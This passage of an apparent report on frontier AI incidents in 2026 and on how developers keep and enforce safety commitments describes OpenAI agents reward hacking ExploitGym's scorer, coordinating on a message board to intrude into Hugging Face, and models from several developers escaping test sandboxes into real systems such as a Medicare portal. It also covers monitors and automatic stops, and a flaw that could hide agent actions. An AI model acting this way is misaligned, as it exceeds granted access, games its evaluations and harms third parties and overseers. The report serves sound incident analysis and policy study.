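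To contain the incident, OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym soon after the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work involving the family of research models responsible. But on 29 July it found and shut down another, little-used version. A developer needs a complete list of its models and where they run to be sure it has stopped them all.

### What caused the breach, and who checked

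OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. It also cites their persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

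METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, independently examined the agents' behaviour, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many already had the answers but mistakenly believed that the scorer would reject those answers if it detected cheating.

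If the agents had mainly been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could concentrate on hiding them better, but agents that try to manipulate the scorer may keep attacking after they have the answers. OpenAI found that its version of the scorer did not make the check the agents anticipated, so the additional intrusions gained them nothing. Giving agents a safe way to abandon an impossible task would address one of the underlying problems, though a model might then give up on difficult tasks it could have solved.

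The outside review was valuable but narrow. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to a copy of METR's text posted by beSpacific (2026). They took no payment from OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Their agreement with the company excluded from the review the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of its investigation and remedies. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The review therefore supports much of the account of how the agents behaved, but the account of how staff responded comes from OpenAI itself.

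METR has since called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers carry out the investigations, or at least review them. A harmless failure may have the same cause as a catastrophic one, which is also why aviation investigators can learn from near misses.

### When misbehaviour counts as an incident

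OpenAI did not disclose every intrusion as quickly. Nolan (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. The company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks that agents were targeting the site.

OpenAI handled the two events differently partly because it classified them differently. It treated the Hugging Face incident as a security breach and followed its conventional response process. SiliconANGLE reports that it regarded the wiki activity as another example of misalignment, which it had already described in its research. The classification matters little to the owner of a wiki, who has to clean up the site in either case. A better test for disclosure would be whether the model affected someone outside the company.

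OpenAI later moved towards that test. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the July breach mainly as a security issue but now sees misalignment as its cause. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations by 25 September. OpenAI's criteria for notification covered models that may have bypassed security controls or disrupted an online service, and misaligned behaviour that harmed a third party's website or service. The company generally does not name the affected organisations, but they may identify themselves.

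The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations by late October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) links to a report that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes from test environments, a case separate from the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI developers. Zvi's *What Also Happened* relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. These totals cannot all refer to the same kind of event, and without a common definition they cannot be used to judge which developer has the worse record.

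### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. The company apologised on 6 October for the access and for its delay in notifying those affected.

The government heard about the access 72 to 101 days after it happened and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI became aware of it, depending on the exact dates in June and August. Hugging Face heard on the day OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI was searching through past activity by August, which may explain why it found the Medicare case so late. That does not explain the further delay before the government heard, because an initial warning needs little more than the name of the system, the date and a contact.

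A developer has reason to check before sending a warning, because a false alarm could make an agency shut down a service that people need, and an incomplete account could send its investigators in the wrong direction. But the developer can label a warning as preliminary and correct it later. For a portal that may contain health information, the agency is also better placed than the developer to judge what the access could mean for patients.

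OpenAI accepted responsibility in the sense that it apologised. Neither an apology nor a voluntary framework that covers only disclosure determines who pays for the agency's investigation or for any harm to patients.

### Incidents at outside testers

Several incidents happened in environments that developers did not run. On 29 July the security firm Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the internet during a test meant to be offline. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but had misconfigured the environment. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and one model attacked that website, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise.

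Irregular was responsible for sealing the test environment. It paused the tests and began repairs, and affected third parties received a warning. OpenAI published an account on 4 August, six days after hearing from Irregular. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers in the same environment, so one tester's mistake can affect several companies.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in a test that began on 25 July. It named several systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute identified 19 events, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and acknowledged its incomplete instructions as a possible cause. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after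 detection. Earlier notice could have helped a developer running the same model elsewhere.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems from a misconfigured third-party environment. Lawmakers note in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, that the earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which it says prompted the investigation. OpenAI's prompt publication therefore helped Anthropic, a competitor, find problems it had missed.

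Anthropic describes the incidents as a failure of operational security combined with two problems in its models: motivated reasoning, which may have let them keep believing the systems were simulated, and recklessness. It also says its internal security did not contribute, because the open internet connection was in someone else's environment. Even if both statements are true, Anthropic chose to run a model with reduced safeguards in that environment. It had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the tests finished, so it relied heavily on the tester to notice problems.

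Meta and Google also had test incidents in 2026 that involved a misconfigured environment or an outside testing firm. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* includes Google in a series of reports of AI misbehaviour that followed the Hugging Face disclosure. A developer cannot avoid this problem by testing only with its own staff, because the Hugging Face breach began in an environment OpenAI ran itself.

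The better-documented cases compare as follows:

| Case | Who noticed | When others heard | Who accepted what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring | Victim on 20 July, public on 21 July | OpenAI says earlier signals could have prompted a response |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI, by August | Government on 10 September | OpenAI apologised for access and delay |
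| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | Irregular | OpenAI on 29 July, public on 4 August | Irregular began repairs; OpenAI promised to review its testing arrangements |
| UK AISI's tests, July | The institute's monitoring, within three days | OpenAI on 3 August, public on 4 August | The institute named its instructions as a possible cause |
| Anthropic's three incidents, from April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Public on 30 July | Anthropic cited its own security operations and its models' conduct |

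### Anthropic's remedies

Anthropic described its remedies on 31 August. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. It then built an automatic monitor that blocks an attempt to escape before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained suspended pending a manual review or a better monitor.

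The company also asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to normally block internet access and to confirm before each evaluation that the block works. It asked them to let the model try to escape under close supervision, check that every task has a solution, and monitor runs continuously. It also asked them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement becomes false if someone leaves a connection open, which may make the model doubt that anything else in the test is real. The instruction would still apply in that case.

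These practices would have addressed much of what went wrong in July. However, they focus on prevention and set no deadline for warning third parties or rule for compensating them. Testers and developers would still need to agree on those terms.

Anthropic also says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as part of an effort that began in April, before it knew of the incidents. The company admits that this large effort overlooked evaluations, where the incidents happened, and especially evaluations by third parties.

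In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added tests aimed at the same behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. This is a good way to learn from the incidents, although the results may be less reliable if models recognise that they are being tested.

### OpenAI's pauses and the September test

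After the July breach, OpenAI temporarily stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on work that could execute code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also describes a two-week pause in a form of training for its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

OpenAI now also sends its most serious alerts to staff on duty at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the approach of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had found sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI also promised to clarify who decides whether to pause activity, warn affected parties and restore service.

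The new arrangements came under pressure on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model in training exploited a configuration error to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours because an expected automatic stop had failed, which confused the staff. Detection had improved greatly since the spring, but containment still depended on the automatic stop.

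OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It resumed after teams of its own agents had searched the new environments for ways out and OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses they found. It now trains frontier models on stored web pages without live internet access. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI publication of 18 November, a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable, so a Control Room failure should no longer leave the model running.

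Employees can also now flag incidents for possible public disclosure, and disagreements go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. This process might have made the wiki case public earlier. But the group consists of company insiders, and organisations outside OpenAI have no vote on what the public learns.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of the improvement. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

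### Agents as holders of access rights

An agent that uses a company's systems needs some form of account, which the company could manage much as it manages an employee's. Each agent would have its own identity and only the access its task requires, as security agencies recommend, and the company would withdraw that access when the task ends. Before the July breach, many of OpenAI's research runs shared one login to the internal service where agents left messages. Separate logins would have made it easier to trace an action to a particular run and to cut off one agent without disturbing the rest.

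Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights or customer data. OpenAI keeps models in a restricted research environment until they pass a safety review. Employees can then use them with the internet and company systems. This resembles a probation period, but it applies to the model rather than to each of the thousands of agents that may run on it.

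The comparison with employees becomes misleading when agents act together. A manager can give a thousand employees narrow access and reasonably assume they will not all combine what they know within hours. In July, more than 50 agents were posting on the message board within a few hours of the first message, and they shared discoveries across tests OpenAI had meant to keep separate. A company therefore has to consider what a group of agents could reach by pooling their access.

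Agents are also poor judges of who has authority over them. One of OpenAI's agents reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but noted that it still had a goal to reach. A second hesitated to run code there until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An employee given that order by a stranger could ask a manager, and would risk losing their job and perhaps going to prison if they obeyed. Rules that depend on such consequences need to be backed by technical limits when they apply to agents.

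### Why responsibility stays with people

Holding an agent responsible for an intrusion would not compensate the victim, even if the agent planned the intrusion and questioned whether it had permission. The agent cannot pay damages, and deleting it would not make up for the harm. Blaming it would also revive the old excuse of blaming the computer for human decisions. In July, people chose to run the models without their usual safeguards, set tasks that no model had solved, let a test continue after an alert and restarted testing after the outage.

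Some of those decisions were reasonable at the time. Testers need to weaken safeguards to find out what a model can do, and nobody can predict every action of a learned system. But a company can be responsible for an intrusion even if nobody foresaw its exact form. A company that runs a dangerous test can still accept the duty to watch it, stop it when the result is unclear, and help anyone it harms.

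A developer that shares duties with a host or tester is still responsible to the victim, though the companies may divide the cost. The developer can pay the victim first and then recover part of the money from a tester that left a connection open. That way, the victim doesn't have to work out which company made which mistake when only the companies have the logs.

OpenAI said in its August report that it would specify more clearly which teams must take part in responding to misalignment. A list of teams helps find expertise, but it can leave the problem of many hands, where so many people are involved that no one is clearly responsible. For each high-risk test, the developer and the tester could each name a person on duty who can stop the test without asking permission, and the developer could name a risk owner who must warn any outsider the model reaches.

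## How far developers keep their commitments

OpenAI, Anthropic and several outside testers promised changes after the incidents of 2026, but outsiders have confirmed only some of those changes. Earlier voluntary commitments have the same problem. A company may sign an agreement and never write the policy it calls for, write a good policy and ignore it, or take great care and publish nothing. Signatures, policies and conduct therefore have to be checked separately. Anyone can check the signatures and published policies, but there is little public evidence of what companies do.

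### Signatures and published frameworks

By December 2025, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish a frontier safety framework. Ten months after the deadline, METR counted 12 of them that had done so. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung Electronics, appear on neither list.

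At least two of the six still had no public framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, recommends that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) each publish one. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, because it signed the EU Code, which requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not published frameworks either, but they did not sign the Seoul commitments, so they have broken no promise of this kind.

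Nobody can calculate a similar rate for the G7's Hiroshima code because it has no signatories. Companies such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have submitted reports voluntarily, and those reports are unaudited.

### What the frameworks promise

In a study for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, Stelling and colleagues assessed all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

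Researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (the highest possible standard), with 25 per cent for a partial treatment. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others checked them for consistency. The researchers published a quotation and their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

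| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
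| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

The median overall score was 18 per cent. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and they accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. A company that adopted, for every criterion, the best provision published by any of the 12 companies would score 54 per cent.

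None of the 12 frameworks scored above 10 per cent for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. No company stated in its framework how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures people in their thousands, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. All 12 frameworks scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

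A low score can also reflect a disagreement about which risks are real. Cohere, which came last, leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because it considers the research on them immature. It received the highest score of any company for explaining how it ranks risks by likelihood and severity.

### Governance on paper

On governance, companies usually describe how they will decide whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for this. They are much less likely to say who can challenge the decision or check it afterwards.

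| Practice | Highest scores | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk owners | Microsoft 75%; Anthropic and Nvidia 50% | The other nine at 25% or less |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%; eight at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%; seven at 0% |
| External audit | G42 90%; Anthropic 75% | OpenAI 50%; Cohere 25% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine at 10% or less |
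| Risk culture | Nvidia 75%; Anthropic and xAI 50% | Eight at 10% or less |
| Channels for speaking up | Anthropic and G42 90%; Microsoft and xAI 75% | OpenAI 25%; most others at 10% or less |

A developer can score well by keeping a narrow promise. Anthropic's outside reviewers, for example, were to check whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether the procedures had reduced the risk.

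Google DeepMind's governance score is low, at 12 per cent, partly because the company revised its framework. The second version named three councils that might approve a response to a dangerous capability, and the third replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may work exactly as before, but readers can no longer tell which body should have acted.

### Why a good document can mislead

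The study's main limitation is that it scores companies' documents, not their conduct. A company will score well for detailed promises it ignores and badly for a short framework, even if its internal practices are strong. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

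The scores for speaking up would mislead an employee choosing where to report a danger. xAI received 75 per cent because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers, and OpenAI received 25 per cent because its framework does not promise to prevent retaliation. But OpenAI forbids retaliation in its separate policy on raising concerns, while campaigners found that xAI had published no such policy.

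The researchers also checked whether a provision was present, not how good it was, so a company can earn credit for a capability threshold that is far too high or an auditor who lacks the necessary skills. Scoring also requires judgement. The study found no measurable standard for safeguards in any framework, such as a maximum rate at which users get past them. That is hard to reconcile with xAI's limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, unless the researchers counted the limit as a measure of danger instead.

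SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third and scored highest on several governance criteria. The researchers disclose this and published their reasons, so readers can check the scores. A framework written with SaferAI's advice unsurprisingly does well on SaferAI's criteria. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### Adoption and invention

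Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance and risk analysis are weak for different reasons. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI developers only have to adopt them. But there may not yet be a sound method for estimating the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, so better risk analysis would require developing one.

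The table below compares the median company's score with the score a company would get by combining the best published provisions. The last column shows how much of the median company's shortfall from 100 per cent it could make up by adopting those provisions.

| Group | Median | Best provisions combined | Shortfall that copying would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 69% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% | 42% |
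| Identification | 16% | 47% | 37% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 27% |

The figures fit the suggestion, but they measure only what companies have written, and promises about governance are easy to write. Naver scored 90 per cent for board oversight because its framework gives final decisions to the board or its risk management committee. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the five that the researchers consider leaders in model capability. The researchers acknowledge that such companies may make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to act on them.

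Microsoft scored 25 per cent for governance and Amazon 21 per cent, well behind Anthropic and OpenAI, even though large companies like these already have audit departments. The two companies may have left existing arrangements out of their frameworks, or ordinary corporate governance may not transfer easily to AI, since an auditor who can check accounts may not be able to judge a test of a model's biological weapons risk.

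Companies could start closing two of the gaps in risk analysis immediately, without inventing new methods. Almost every company scored zero for asking outsiders how much risk would be acceptable, and ten of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled.

The distinction is therefore useful for individual practices but too simple for whole groups of them. It also does not explain why companies have not adopted practices they could copy. A risk officer who can stop a launch takes some control away from the chief executive, and many executives would resist that however well the role works in banks. More research will not overcome that resistance, but it could help estimate probabilities.

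### Compliance with the White House commitments

The White House commitments of 2023 are older than most of the frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compared them with what companies disclose about their actions. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the original wording. A company received one point for an indicator if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator required, and zero otherwise.

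Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. It is hard to decide, for example, what a company must do to "advance privacy".

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple last with four. Companies that signed earlier did better:

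| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

Apple had five months before the cut-off, but the companies that signed in 2023 all had more than 15. Wang and colleagues think the commitments suited the first seven signatories better. Some later signatories barely develop models of their own, so a promise to protect unreleased weights had little relevance to them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

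Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The study reports an average for this commitment of 17 per cent in its abstract and 23 per cent in its table of results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has zero in one version and full marks in the other. The overall averages match the table, in which ten of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points.

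A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. But at least one company met each of the three indicators for weight security, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

High scores also call for caution. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, largely because those that make no such products received the points automatically. The study cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because a company that already tested its models in 2022 would earn the same points as one that started because of its promise.

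### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute considers more kinds of evidence. For its July 2026 index, seven specialists in AI and its governance graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public sources and a survey of the companies. The specialists could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
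|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

The table omits two areas, current harms and "existential safety" (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole). No company received a grade above D+ for existential safety.

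The index includes evidence about conduct that a study of documents would miss. For example, its reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

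Z.ai and Alibaba received D- for safety frameworks although neither has published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, but it says the same about DeepSeek, which received an F.

The evidence also ends five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had the best result for risk assessment because it tested its models more broadly than others and worked with a range of outside testers. Those are good reasons for a high grade, but the breach began during a test. A company can score well on an index for the amount of testing it does, even if the index doesn't cover whether it contains those tests safely.

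### Where the ratings agree

The table compares the results for companies that appear in at least two of the ratings.

| Company | White House commitments | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not rated |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not rated |
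| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not rated |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not rated |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic come first and second in all three ratings. For the eight companies in both percentage columns, the rank correlation is about 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because all three ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. If Anthropic and OpenAI publish more than their competitors, they would lead every column whether or not they are safer.

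The percentages are not comparable because OpenAI scored 83 per cent against a standard that often required only one suitable public document, and 33 per cent against a standard based on nuclear power and aviation.

Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study but well below it in the other two. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework commits more firmly to modelling threats and monitoring released models, while other ratings also count research and published test results. xAI's result depends even more on the method. Its framework scored close to the median, but the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

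METR's comparison of the frameworks looks more favourable than SaferAI's because it records only whether a framework covers a subject. METR counts nine frameworks that state when or how often the company will test its models, but SaferAI gave seven of the 12 a score of 10 per cent or less for how often they promise to test. METR also includes xAI among the companies with provisions on weight security, while SaferAI gave xAI zero for its security measures because it writes only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards".

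### The companies' replies and their conduct

Eight companies have published accounts of how they meet the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for listing each promise beside the action it has taken, but they reject some of the other companies' claims. Meta argued that publishing material about its models counted as sharing information with governments and other companies, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

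Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index answered the institute's survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its promise to pause. That reason may justify a different promise, but it does not show that Anthropic kept the original.

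The best evidence that developers keep their commitments comes from occasions when doing so was expensive. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This refusal is more convincing evidence than any score for a document. But when an interviewer later asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a person had made the final decision. A company that cannot see how a customer uses its model has to rely on the customer to say whether the use stays within its limits.

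Outsiders working inside a developer could observe much more than those who only read its publications. They might include the external auditors that developers are due to hire by the end of December 2026 under the White House Accord. OpenAI has also announced that it is allowing what the blogger Zvi, in *AI #197*, calls "at least some form of embedded evaluators". Both arrangements could produce evidence about conduct that the existing ratings lack. The public will learn from that evidence only if these outsiders can publish unwelcome findings, which none of the 12 frameworks in SaferAI's study promised to allow.

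## How voluntary commitments are enforced

A voluntary commitment is enforced only if somebody notices when a developer breaks it, somebody with influence judges it to be a breach, and the developer suffers a real loss as a result. Several mechanisms can meet these conditions, but most are weak on at least one.

| Means of enforcement | Who detects a breach | Who judges it | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
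| Reputation and staff pressure | Journalists, campaigners, employees | Customers, recruits, colleagues | Sales, staff and goodwill |
| Contracts and insurance | Customers and insurers | The customer or insurer, then a court or arbitrator | Lost business, damages, dearer cover |
| Deception law | Regulators, often with help from insiders | A regulator or court | Court orders, penalties, surrendered profits |
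| Negligence law | The injured person | A judge or jury | Compensation for the harm |
| External audit | The auditor | Whoever receives the auditor's report | Nothing, unless that person acts |
| Statutes on frontier AI | Regulators, relying heavily on developers' own reports | A court or the European Commission | From $1 million per violation in California to 3 per cent of turnover in the EU |

### Reputation and staff pressure

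Bad publicity enforces a commitment best when outsiders can recognise the breach. Anyone could see that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card, but if a company skips an internal test, only its staff may know. Customers must also care enough to leave, and people who use a chatbot to draft emails have little reason to switch if its maker protects model weights badly.

Employees know more than outsiders and are hard to replace. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and he was reinstated within days. This showed how much power staff have, but they used it to reverse a decision by the body that was supposed to oversee him. Many employees also own shares, so they can lose money if a safety dispute delays a product.

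California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many engineers who might notice one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, employers must also tell staff about their rights and maintain anonymous reporting channels.

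Employees can sue under SB 53, but Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) notes that they can obtain only injunctions and their lawyers' fees. An engineer who loses valuable shares after reporting a danger would have to seek compensation under another law, such as California's general whistleblower statute. SB 53 also offers no reward for reporting, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

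### Contracts and insurance

A customer can turn a developer's voluntary promise into a binding one by writing it into a contract. The payment card industry does this on a large scale. Shops and payment processors must meet the 12 requirements of its Data Security Standard to handle card payments. No law created the standard, but a shop that cannot take cards loses much of its trade.

Government buyers have similar power. Cloud companies need authorisation under the FedRAMP programme to sell to US federal agencies, and can lose it if their security falls below the required standard. But some agencies, frustrated by delays in authorising new suppliers, have used services without authorisation. A buyer who badly wants a frontier model might also overlook a broken commitment.

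Customers also bargain mainly for their own protection. A bank will insist that a developer keep the bank's data secret, but has less reason to pay for safeguards against a model attacking strangers.

An insurer that has agreed to pay for harm to strangers has a more direct interest in preventing it. It can inspect a developer before offering cover and charge less if the safeguards are good. But to set a price, it needs to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are, and frontier AI has few loss records. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion leaves the developer to bear the loss and removes the insurer's reason to inspect its safeguards.

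### Deception law and the FTC investigation

A company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers, even though the promise was voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

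On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation covers possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The agency did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

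The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas in mid-October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some of the companies' marketing materials. A deception case needs both, because the agency has to compare what a company told the public with what it did.

The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It normally obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can then seek a little over $50,000 for each violation of the order. The order may matter more than the money, since the FTC can use it to require outside assessments for many years.

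Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that on 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate lawsuits accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Most of the allegations concern children and vulnerable users, but the states also cite intrusions by AI agents. According to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, they want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. This restriction would be stricter than any in the voluntary frameworks.

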